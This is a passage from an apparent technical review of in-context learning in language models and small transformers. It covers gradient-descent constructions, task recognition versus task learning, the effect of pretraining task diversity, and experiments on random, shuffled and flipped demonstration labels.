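                   output = 0.4 × (2 × 2 + 5 × 3) = 7.6
```

The two calculations agree because they add up the same products in a different order. A second layer can take a second step because the first layer also replaces the answer in each example token with the remaining error, which is 2 − 2.8 = −0.8 for the first example and 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 for the second. Applying the same operation to these errors changes the prediction by 0.4 × (−0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) = −0.4, to 7.2.

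Swapping the two answers changes the first layer's output from 7.6 to 6.4. The inputs and answers are the same and only their pairing is different, so this is task learning in Pan and colleagues' strict sense.

Akyürek and colleagues' construction is closer to a normal transformer. It keeps softmax and the other standard parts, and uses several layers to take a step on a single example. Their construction for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, needs larger hidden states.

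### What trained networks compute

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might produce different ones. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems with ten inputs. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones so closely that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* explains this match by proving that a gradient step gives the lowest possible loss for one such layer on random linear regression data.

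Larger networks match plain gradient descent less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well. A single softmax head could not match even one gradient step, though two heads can come close if one subtracts from the other. When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, as they do in text, a two-layer network first copied each answer next to its input and then did as well as one gradient step.

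Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm depends on the network's depth. In problems with eight inputs, gradient descent described one-layer networks best, though not closely. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to recover given quantities from hidden states. In a network trained on four-input problems, the probes could recover Σ y_i·x_i, the sum in the first gradient step, from about layer 7, and the fitted weights from about layer 12. Other algorithms for linear regression use the same sum, so this is stronger evidence for a fitting procedure in general than for gradient descent in particular.

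When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the answers, the network's predictions were closest to ridge regression with the penalty derived from Bayesian inference. The learning view is therefore compatible with the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues, because fitting weights to data can be the same calculation as updating a prior over all possible weights. But the prior here covers every linear function, whereas in recognition it covers only familiar tasks.

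### The gap between regression and web text

The main objection is that these networks were trained on the same kind of problem they were tested on. Every training prompt was a list of inputs and answers from a linear function (or a tree, or a small network), so the training directly rewarded learning from examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that a language model trains on ordinary text, where in-context learning emerges without being the explicit objective. Transformers can learn such an algorithm, but this doesn't show that they learn it from web text. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open how far their results apply to large language models.

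Shen and colleagues also doubt that the constructed weights resemble real ones. At the width of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the model's actual matrices are far denser. The construction also scales its output by the number of examples but does not specify how the model would obtain that number.

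Their behavioural argument is that gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but in-context learning doesn't. They gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and found that the output probabilities varied by different amounts under in-context learning and under gradient descent. This is a good argument against the two being exactly equivalent, but a weaker one against learning, because positional encoding can make a model sensitive to order however it uses the examples, as Chlon and colleagues found.

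Dai and colleagues (2023) reported that demonstrations and fine-tuning change the attention outputs of real language models in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and added a model with random weights as a control. An untrained model can't do in-context learning, so its similarity score should be near zero. On film-review sentiment, the corrected score was 0.05 for the trained model and 0.09 for the untrained one, where 1 would mean identical directions of change. The untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five datasets. On a second measure, which compares where the attention goes, the trained model scored higher on three of the five.

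Deutch and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from later layers, while each layer of a model reading a prompt can use only information from earlier ones. A version of gradient descent without this mismatch was more similar to in-context learning, but the average score on the first measure rose only from 0.10 to 0.17. So there is little evidence that language models literally fine-tune themselves on their prompts. They could still learn from demonstrations by some other algorithm, and researchers can test this by giving them tasks they are unlikely to know.

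### Language models on formal tasks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) tested this on nine tasks with generated strings, graphs, mazes and transactions, eight of which have yes-or-no answers. One task is to decide whether a binary string has an even number of zeros, and another is to decide whether a path visits every point of a graph once. The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 MoE and Mixtral 8x7B, all trained to follow instructions. Prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples. Some contained only the examples, while others also described the task or asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought).

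De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a task should score about 95%. The table shows each model's best percentage accuracy across all the prompts. The last column shows the best accuracy among three conventional methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5 | Mixtral | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
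| Find "abcabb" in a string | 96 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Even number of zeros | 76 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 95 |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 71 | 77 | 54 | 55 | 72 |
| Check a series of stack operations | 86 | 92 | 66 | 76 | 72 |
| Check a path through a graph | 93 | 92 | 86 | 85 | – |
| Connect two parts of a maze path | 83 | 72 | 79 | 81 | – |
| Check a path through a maze | 70 | 61 | 66 | 60 | – |
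| Check a vending machine balance | 94 | 90 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| Compute a vending machine balance | 18 | 20 | 15 | 20 | – |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and on seven of the nine tasks the best average across models came with 50 or 100. One would expect fewer to be enough if the examples only had to indicate a familiar task. De Wynter notes that Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) also found gains from more examples, on both natural-language and other problems, though mainly in a single model.

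The comparison with conventional methods puts the language models at a disadvantage, because those methods learned from 2,000 training items, while the prompts had at most 100.

Some of the improvement comes from learning the answer format rather than the task. When the task was to connect two parts of a maze path, prompts with only two examples and no description scored 9% on average, far below the 50% expected from guessing. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and two examples often weren't enough to convey the format. With 100 examples, these prompts scored 77%. Roughly, the rise from 9% to 50% could come from learning the format, and only the remaining 27 points require knowledge of mazes. Those 27 points are still a substantial gain, given that the prompts never stated the rule.

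Another test replaced the words of the task description with random ones. Accuracy started low, but with enough examples it was nearly as high as with a real description. So the examples can make up for missing instructions, which is consistent with both explanations.

A result with GPT-4o is harder to explain on the learning view. When every example in the prompt had a negative answer, average accuracy was at least as high as with the normal mix, though it varied more. Such examples can't show by contrast how a "yes" differs from a "no", so at least some of GPT-4o's accuracy must have come from elsewhere, such as the task descriptions in most of the prompts or knowledge of similar problems from training.

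De Wynter's main criterion for learning requires more than rising accuracy. It adapts probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory in which the examples and test items come from the same distribution, by requiring that error also stay low when the test items come from a different one. De Wynter made test sets that differed from the examples to increasing degrees, for instance in the size of the mazes. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, with a fitted slope that averaged −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, though this figure varied widely, and −0.4 for prompts with only examples. Performance was also uneven across related tasks. The average best score was 94% for finding a pattern in a string and 63% for checking a path through a maze, although a simple machine with no memory beyond its current state can do both.

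De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt without fully working out the rule. This seems right for the models tested. Their failures on shifted data don't favour recognition over learning, because the conventional methods, such as decision trees, clearly learn from their examples and also got worse on shifted data in every task but the one with zeros. The models tested are also old now, and de Wynter left out reasoning models, expecting them to do better on these tasks but remain inconsistent.

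*MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models with up to 1,024 examples, each a row from a table in a field such as finance or biology. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 57.8% to 60.0% for GPT-5 mini, from 51.8% to 53.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 59.1% to 63.5% for a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. After further pretraining on artificial tables, the Qwen model scored 58.4% with 8 examples and 63.1% with 16, and with 128 or more it beat GPT-5 mini by about 12% on average. These results extend the regression experiments to a real language model. They suggest that training on many small learning problems can teach a general method for using examples, and that Qwen's original training had taught only a weaker one.

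### Newer tests, and learning by combination

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how three model families follow abstract rules. Copying internal activations between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% when the prompt had no examples, and from 17% to 88% when it had one. Wessel concludes that the mechanism for following abstract rules is in the weights before any demonstration, and that the examples supply its input. This fits both task recognition and task learning, since a general procedure from pretraining can also count as a known task.

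*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between observations of an unfamiliar world in a prompt, from which the model has to infer new meanings and rules, and demonstrations of how to solve a task in such a world. More demonstrations improved performance, but probes could read the new world's structure from the hidden states equally well regardless of the number of demonstrations. The model learns new facts from the observations, while the demonstrations seem to help it use what it has already inferred, which is closer to recognition. Demonstrations from other worlds also helped on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each have their own rule.

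Learning from a prompt is still unreliable when the new material is long and complex. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that frontier models solve fewer than 30% of the 1,899 tasks in CL-bench, where the answers depend on long documents. Their answers tend to look plausible but fail when checked closely. CL-bench tests learning from documents rather than worked examples, so it is only indirect evidence about few-shot prompts.

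A model may also combine several tasks from pretraining into a new one. Xie and colleagues had suggested something similar as an extension of their theory, and experiments in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024), built from text classification tasks, support this account. The paper also gives counterexamples both to the idea that models just select a known task and to the idea that they run a general learning algorithm on the demonstrations. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) likewise concludes that in-context learning is more than memorisation but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. If so, a language model can learn new mappings, but only those it can build from what it learned in pretraining.

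### What would count as learning

For linear regression, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) counts success as "true" in-context learning only if the weight vector was not among the pretraining tasks, and as retrieval otherwise. Garg and colleagues could apply this test because they had generated all the training data. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a mapping that pretraining could not have supplied, such as one the experimenter draws at random for each prompt. If the model learns this mapping from the demonstrations, its accuracy on new inputs should rise with the number of correct pairs.

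Task recognition could explain performance that stops improving after ten examples, because ten yes-or-no answers can in principle pick out one rule from about a thousand. Improvement that continues to a hundred examples is harder to explain this way, especially if rules with more unknowns need more examples, as they do in regression.

De Wynter's results show that this kind of experiment needs several controls. The prompt should not describe the rule, and the scoring should separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones. The experimenter should also run the same prompts with shuffled answers.

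## The case for two mechanisms, and how pretraining decides which one appears

Language models can recognize sentiment classification from a few reviews, and small transformers can fit linear functions that they never saw in training. Many researchers therefore think that in-context learning involves both task recognition and task learning. Experiments on small transformers suggest that which one a model uses depends on the number of examples in the prompt, the number of different tasks in pretraining, and the length of pretraining.

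### Two predictors and a new task

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the two mechanisms as Bayesian predictors that differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor, which corresponds to task recognition, has a prior that covers only the tasks in the training data. The generalising predictor, which corresponds to task learning, has a prior that covers the whole family those tasks came from.

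Suppose that every task has the form y = w·x plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and that the training data contained only two tasks, y = x and y = 3x. The memorising predictor weights each of the two slopes by how well it fits the examples, and predicts with the weighted average:

```
weight of slope w  ∝  exp( − Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i)² / (2 × 0.25) )
```

The generalising predictor allows any slope. Its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and averaging over all slopes gives ridge regression:

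```
w  =  Σ_i x_i·y_i / (Σ_i x_i² + 0.25)
```

Now the prompt contains an example of a new task, y = 5x. At x = 1 the answer is 5 (ignoring noise). A slope of 3 misses this by 2 and a slope of 1 misses it by 4, so their weights are e^−8 and e^−32. Both fit badly, but 3 is about 26 billion times as probable as 1, so the memorising predictor predicts 6 at x = 2. The generalising predictor estimates a slope of 5/1.25 = 4 and predicts 8. The table shows how the predictions at x = 2 change with further examples at x = 1, and adds the familiar task y = 3x for comparison.

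| Examples | New task: memorising | New task: generalising | Seen task: memorising | Seen task: generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Right answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

More examples of the new task don't help the memorising predictor. On the seen task, it does better than the generalising predictor because it only has to choose between two slopes, which takes only one example.

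### How examples select a task and then move it

A single prior can also produce both kinds of behaviour. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, assume that pretraining tasks come in clusters, such as many slopes close to 1 and many close to 3. The prior is then a mixture of bell curves, one for each cluster. Examples in the prompt both raise the probability of the clusters that fit them and shift the centre of each cluster towards the slope that fits them best.

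In the running example, with k examples at x = 1 and y = 5, the cluster that started at slope 3 has its centre at

```
(3 + k·δ·5) / (1 + k·δ)      where δ = variance of slopes within the cluster / noise variance
```

If the variance within the cluster is 0.0625, then δ is 0.25. The prediction at x = 2 is 4 with no examples, 6.8 with one, 8.0 with four and 9.2 with sixteen. The first example moves almost all the weight to the cluster around 3, which accounts for the rise from 4 to 6. The rest of the increase comes from shifting. Narrower clusters have a smaller δ, so they need more examples to shift by the same amount.

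Lin and Lee call it task retrieval (task recognition in this report) when re-weighting dominates, and task learning when shifting dominates. They tested GPT-4 with prompts that showed altered sums such as 48 (?) 73 = 122, in which the answer is always one more than the true sum. The table shows their results as accuracies, converted from error rates.

| Examples | Gives the ordinary sum | Gives the sum plus one |
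|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

With one or two examples, GPT-4 usually gives the ordinary sum, even though every example contradicts it. By eight examples, it usually follows the new rule. A poster by Lin and Lee reports the same switch in GPT-3.5's probabilities. For "5 @ 8", GPT-3.5 gave the ordinary sum, 13, a probability of 93% after three examples. After 30 more examples, it gave the new rule's answer, 14, a probability of 66%.

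The theory also predicts that wrong labels will do little harm in short prompts, where the demonstrations only have to identify the right cluster, and more harm in long ones, where the model begins to fit the labels.

### When a few examples select the wrong task

On the passage-completion task LAMBADA, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in accuracy on artificial documents. Lin and Lee call this pattern early ascent because the error rises before it falls. They suggest that the first examples can make a model retrieve the wrong task.

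Lin and Lee's simplest example has two clusters. In the first, y is about −x and the inputs are centred on +1. In the second, y is about x and the inputs are centred on −1. The prompt combines the function y = x with inputs centred on +1, so the inputs fit the first cluster, but the answers fit the second, which is the right one. The answers are weaker evidence because they are noisier than the inputs in the training data. By Lin and Lee's formula, each example counts on average 1 unit of log-probability against the wrong cluster and 2 against the right one, so the odds move towards the wrong cluster by a factor of about 2.7 per example.

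In the computed results, retrieval dominates up to about 32 examples and the error grows. With more examples, shifting dominates and the error falls. Lin and Lee prove that this pattern occurs if the clusters are narrow enough and the most misleading task gives a larger error than the model makes with no examples.

They also give a language example, an English-to-Korean translation prompt that paired the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation and then asked "What is the color of banana?" GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, apparently having retrieved question answering instead of translation. This is a single prompt, but it shows what a wrong retrieval might look like. To confirm the explanation for LAMBADA, someone would have to identify the wrong task that GPT-3 retrieves there.

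### How many tasks pretraining has to contain

Lin and Lee's predictor can learn new tasks because its training distribution includes the space around each cluster. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers only on a fixed list of linear functions. Each function took eight numbers as input, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. The ideal solution to this training problem is always the memorising predictor, however long the list.

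With up to about 64 functions in the list, the networks closely matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on those functions and badly on new ones. With longer lists, they moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new functions than the memorising predictor, although their training loss was higher than the lowest possible.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more prompts without adding functions. As expected, the extra training pushed networks towards memorising when the list had up to 2^14 (16,384) functions, but it brought them closer to ridge regression when the list had 2^15 (32,768) or more. The task-diversity threshold is the number of functions at which the effect of more training reverses.

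Imprecise memory of individual functions doesn't fully explain the networks' success on new functions. A network may store functions only roughly when there are too many to store exactly. To test this explanation, Raventós and colleagues replaced each function in the memorising predictor's prior with a bell curve, and chose the width that gave the best results on new functions. The resulting prior resembles Lin and Lee's, but the networks still did better than the predictor that used it.

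The threshold depends on the network and the problem. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2^11 and 2^12 functions. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also lowered it, though performance got worse. With 8, 16 and 32 input numbers, the threshold was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16. It doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, whereas the number of functions needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

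### How long training lasts

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two kinds of behaviour in linear regression, predicting balls drawn from urns, and classifying noisy items. They also varied the length of training. With a moderate number of tasks, the networks first generalised and later switched to memorising, a pattern known as transient generalisation.

They explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. In their model, a network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors:

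```
weight of memorising predictor  =  1 / (1 + e^(−η))

where  η  =  γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL  −  ΔK
```

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity from the size of each predictor's compressed code and data. Early in training, when N is small, the complexity penalty outweighs the loss term and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term overtakes the penalty and the network memorises. Training on more tasks delays this switch by raising ΔK and by making the two predictors more alike, which lowers ΔL.

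Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model's three free parameters to the networks' outputs. Across many conditions, the model explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, and it did about as well on the urn task. It also reproduced the finding that wider networks memorise more. The measure of complexity is less convincing, because in three of the classification conditions the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

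They also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, but the memorising one faster. They expect the networks to end up closer to the memorising predictor, perhaps after very long training. For this claim, Raventós and colleagues had measured only the distance to ridge regression, so both sets of measurements can be right. The two groups still disagree about what would happen in training runs longer than either carried out. When Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times as long, to two million steps, the threshold stayed where it was.

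### Separate circuits in small transformers

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside networks that make this switch. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed list of Markov chains, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. A network can generalise by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. It can also memorise the tables, identify which chain produced the sequence, and look up the probabilities for the next state. Memorising works with shorter sequences but fails on chains that are not on the list.

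To find the parts responsible, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. The two strategies used different circuits:

- The generalising networks had an induction head, an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what came next. The first layer prepares for this by attaching to each state the one before it.
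- In the memorising networks, the first layer also collected pairs of neighbouring states, but the second pooled them over the whole sequence into a representation of the chain. Later parts of the network combined this representation with the current state to retrieve the right probabilities.

This is better evidence for two mechanisms than behaviour alone, since one circuit could have produced both kinds of prediction. But Gibson and colleagues found that, in a simplified model, the memorising design can also generalise under some architectures. So finding such a circuit in a larger model would not prove that the model only recognises tasks.

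Gibson and colleagues also found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the memorising circuit forms first, and the network never develops the induction head. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises first and memorises later. The delay before it memorises grows so steeply near the upper threshold that it appears to become infinite there. Above that threshold, the network can't reliably store the chains, and they hypothesise that it generalises indefinitely. If the same holds for regression, Wurgaft and colleagues would be right about lists shorter than the upper threshold, and Raventós and colleagues about longer ones.

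### Competition during the pretraining of language models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for a similar contest in real language models. Their models had between 410 million and 65 billion parameters, and the developers had released checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining. For each model, they tested 16 checkpoints on 16 classification datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels, and learning by accuracy with symbols as labels.

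They count competition between two neighbouring checkpoints if one accuracy rises and the other falls, each by more than one percentage point. Its intensity is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise, or zero if there is no competition. If recognition accuracy rises from 40% to 44% while learning accuracy falls from 36% to 34%, the intensity is 2/4 = 0.5.

Every model they checked showed some competition, and in some models it appeared in more than half of the intervals. Models with more intense competition on average tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary few-shot prompts at the end of pretraining (a correlation of −0.714). In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, competition started earlier in larger models but was mostly less intense. Wang and colleagues suggest that recognition and learning compete for limited resources, such as neurons, and that larger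 models have more of them.

I don't think these results establish that the two abilities compete. Two unrelated accuracies that fluctuate at random would move in opposite directions about half the time, and the measured rates are mostly around or below that. The rates also depend heavily on the number of checkpoints. For Pythia-6.9B, the share of intervals with competition rises from 12.5% with 8 checkpoints to 53% with 32, while for MiniCPM-2B it falls from 62.5% to 37.5%. Larger models tend to have both lower intensity and better final accuracy, so model size alone might explain the correlation between the two.

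An earlier version of the paper, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), reported that few-shot accuracy tends to rise during competition, while the later version reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't run controlled pretraining experiments, in which only one factor changes at a time.

Their attempt to combine the two abilities is more informative. They took the Pythia-1B checkpoint that was best at recognition and the one that was best at learning, gave the first a prompt with random labels and the second a prompt with symbols, and averaged their probabilities, using weights that depended on how far each checkpoint's accuracy exceeded guessing. The combination scored 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for Pythia-1B alone and 52.8% for Pythia-12B. This suggests that the two prompts bring out complementary information, although averaging predictions often improves accuracy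 anyway.

### Whether learning is recognition over more tasks

Pan and colleagues themselves raised the objection that learning may be an advanced form of recognition, and the two predictors help make it precise. The generalising predictor gives every possible slope some prior probability, so one could say that it recognises y = 5x among infinitely many tasks. Lin and Lee's addition experiment allows a similar reading, because GPT-4 has probably seen rules that add one to a sum, and a rare but known task would also need several examples to become more probable than ordinary addition.

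The remaining difference between the two mechanisms is whether a model's prior extends beyond the tasks it saw in pretraining. Whether this matters in practice depends on how densely those tasks cover the space of possible tasks. Suppose the memorising predictor had seen 65 tasks, with slopes spaced 0.25 apart from −8 to 8. After four examples of y = 5.1x, it would average over the neighbouring slopes and correctly predict 10.2 at x = 2, even though it had not seen a slope of 5.1. A behavioural test of this kind could not then distinguish recognition from learning.

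With eight slopes to find instead of one, the same spacing would take 65^8 tasks, or about 300 trillion. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained needed only about 30,000 to match ridge regression on new functions, where the memorising predictor did much worse. In such a sparsely covered space, the two accounts make different predictions:

- On a new task, a model that only recognises should settle on a familiar task that fits the examples, and further examples shouldn't remove the error. A model that learns should keep improving.
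- With few examples, a model that recognises should do better on tasks from pretraining than on equally simple new ones. In a model that learns, any such gap should close as examples accumulate.
- Adding more text about the same tasks to pretraining should strengthen recognition, while adding more kinds of task should favour learning.

These predictions are hard to test in large language models because, as Raventós and colleagues note, it isn't clear how to divide a web corpus into tasks or count them. A test with two arbitrary labels is also weaker than it looks, since there are only two ways to assign them. Ten symbols can be randomly assigned to ten categories in 3,628,800 ways, and a model is unlikely to have stored each one as a separate task.

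Even if the model recognises that the symbols represent familiar categories, it still has to work out from the pairs which symbol represents which category, and that is task learning by Pan and colleagues' definition.

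## Whether correct labels matter: experiments with random, flipped and meaningless labels

If a language model needs demonstrations only to recognise a task, it should do nearly as well when their labels are wrong. Min and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that random labels reduced performance very little on average. Later experiments found much larger drops on some datasets, in larger models and with more demonstrations. Other researchers reversed the labels or replaced them with symbols, which tests more directly whether a model can learn from how inputs are paired with labels.

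### Random labels

Min and colleagues used six language models, including GPT-J and GPT-3, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. One of them, MetaICL, had extra training on tasks presented as few-shot prompts. The researchers count 12 models because they ran each one with two prediction methods, direct and channel.

Direct prediction, the ordinary method, compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the fifth review in the film prompt. Channel prediction puts the label before the review, both in the demonstrations and in the new example. It tries each label in turn and picks the one that makes the words of the new review more probable.

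```
direct:   choose the label y with the highest  p(y | demonstrations, x_test)
channel:  choose the label y with the highest  p(x_test | demonstrations, y)
```

By Bayes' rule, the two methods would agree if the model's probabilities were fully consistent and both labels were equally likely beforehand. In real models they often disagree, and direct prediction depends more on the labels in the prompt.

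The tests covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. GPT-3 and one other large model ran on only six of the 26. When Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels with random ones from the label space, scores fell by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. (The classification scores are macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight however common it is.)

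Demonstrations kept much of their benefit even when every label was wrong. On multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of its improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations. On classification it lost nearly 10 points, but it still did better than with no demonstrations. Adding more than eight demonstrations hardly helped, whether the labels were correct or random. This fits task recognition better than task learning, since ordinary supervised training usually keeps improving with more labelled data.

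Random labels don't completely remove the pairing between inputs and labels. With two labels, half of the random ones are correct on average. In about one in five prompts with 16 demonstrations, at least 11 labels agree with the true rule or at least 11 agree with its reverse. These chance patterns should roughly cancel out over many prompts. Random labels also add noise, which is a more serious problem because it can weaken the evidence for a known task. A loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model was learning from the pairs.

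A small drop in performance can also be misleading, because a model that can't do the task even with correct labels will score about the same without them. With direct prediction, three of the six models, including GPT-J, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

### Inputs, label words and layout

To find out what else the demonstrations contribute, Min and colleagues kept the labels random and changed other parts of the prompt. They tested GPT-J and MetaICL on nine of the datasets.

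| Change to the demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|
| News sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower, except in MetaICL with direct prediction |
| Random English words in place of the labels | 5 to 16 points lower with direct prediction; at most 2 points lower, and sometimes higher, with channel prediction |
| No labels, or no inputs | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

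In direct prediction, the model has to produce the label, so seeing the possible answers helps. Random words probably did so little harm in channel prediction because the experimenter supplies the possible answers.

In the last row, a prompt without labels lacks the label space as well as the layout, so the right comparison is with prompts that use random words as labels, which also lack the label space but keep the layout. With channel prediction on classification, GPT-J kept 87% of the benefit of correct demonstrations when real inputs were paired with random words, and did much worse without any labels. MetaICL with direct prediction kept 95% of the benefit when random news sentences were paired with random labels from the right set. So the layout lets a model use the inputs or the labels even when the other half of each demonstration is irrelevant.

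In another variant, every demonstration paired the test input with a random label. The inputs were as relevant as possible, but the models did significantly worse than with most other kinds of demonstration. Min and colleagues suggest that the repeated text begins to look like a separator between examples, which changes the layout.

They concluded that their models did not learn new tasks, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt. They also accept a broader definition that includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format in the prompt, and by that definition the models did learn. They expected in-context learning to fail on tasks whose rule the model had not already acquired in pretraining. Experiments with random labels on familiar tasks can't test this prediction.

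### What the average hides

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the random-label test on 17 classification datasets. They mainly used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. Instead of only comparing correct and random labels, they varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line:

```
accuracy  =  β_0 + β_1 · s
```

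They call the slope β_1 the sensitivity. In their main set-up it averaged 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points as the labels went from all correct to all wrong. It ranged from slightly negative on some datasets to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset.

The table below shows some of their accuracies as percentages. Shuffled labels are the correct labels reassigned among the same inputs, so unlike random labels, they can't change how often each label appears.

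| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | Correct | Shuffled | Random | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, GPT-NeoX | 21.2 | 67.4 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 34.8 |
| Financial sentiment, GPT-NeoX | 21.9 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 33.6 | 25.0 |
| Hate speech, GPT-NeoX | 89.5 | 85.0 | 89.5 | 71.3 | 13.2 |
| Entailment, GPT-NeoX | 52.7 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
| Film reviews, GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 70.7 |
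| Film reviews, GPT-J | 75.5 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 49.4 |

The result for question types is good evidence that the pairing matters. Shuffling cuts accuracy almost in half, although the prompt still contains the same questions and labels.

The hate speech result is weaker evidence about pairing, although it looks more dramatic. Nearly 90% of the items have the same correct label, and with shuffled labels, GPT-NeoX's accuracy and F1 score both match those of a model that always gives that label. When all the demonstrations are wrong, the common label becomes rare in the prompt, so a model that simply favours frequent labels will do very badly. Financial sentiment is an intermediate case. Shuffling lowers performance by 23 points and random labels lower it by 47, so about half of the loss from random labels may come from the changed balance.

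Yoo and colleagues suspected this problem, so they repeated the test on datasets with unequal classes, using the same number of demonstrations for each label. The average sensitivity was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so label balance explains only part of the effect.

By contrast, the labels hardly matter in entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but GPT-NeoX is barely better than guessing even when they are correct. Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivities below 0.1 mostly occurred on tasks the models couldn't do. Including such tasks in an average makes wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

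To compare tasks, they also calculated the share of the demonstrations' benefit that depends on correct labels:

```
label effect  =  (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels)
                 / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)
```

For question types, this ratio is (67.4 − 42.6) / (67.4 − 21.2), or about 54%. For film reviews with GPT-J, it is well over 100% because the model does worse with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none. Yoo and colleagues cap this value at 100%. On the same reviews, random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's score by only about 3 points. Results also varied widely between samples of demonstrations, so a single model or dataset is a poor guide to the general effect.

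The prediction method accounts for much of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, whose largest gap between correct and random labels was nearly 14 F1 points, for GPT-J on financial sentiment with channel prediction. For the same model and dataset with direct prediction, Yoo and colleagues reported F1 scores of 55.1 with correct labels and 19.1 with random labels, a gap of 36 points. They also found lower sensitivity with channel prediction in general, with more detailed prompt wording, and after correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels.

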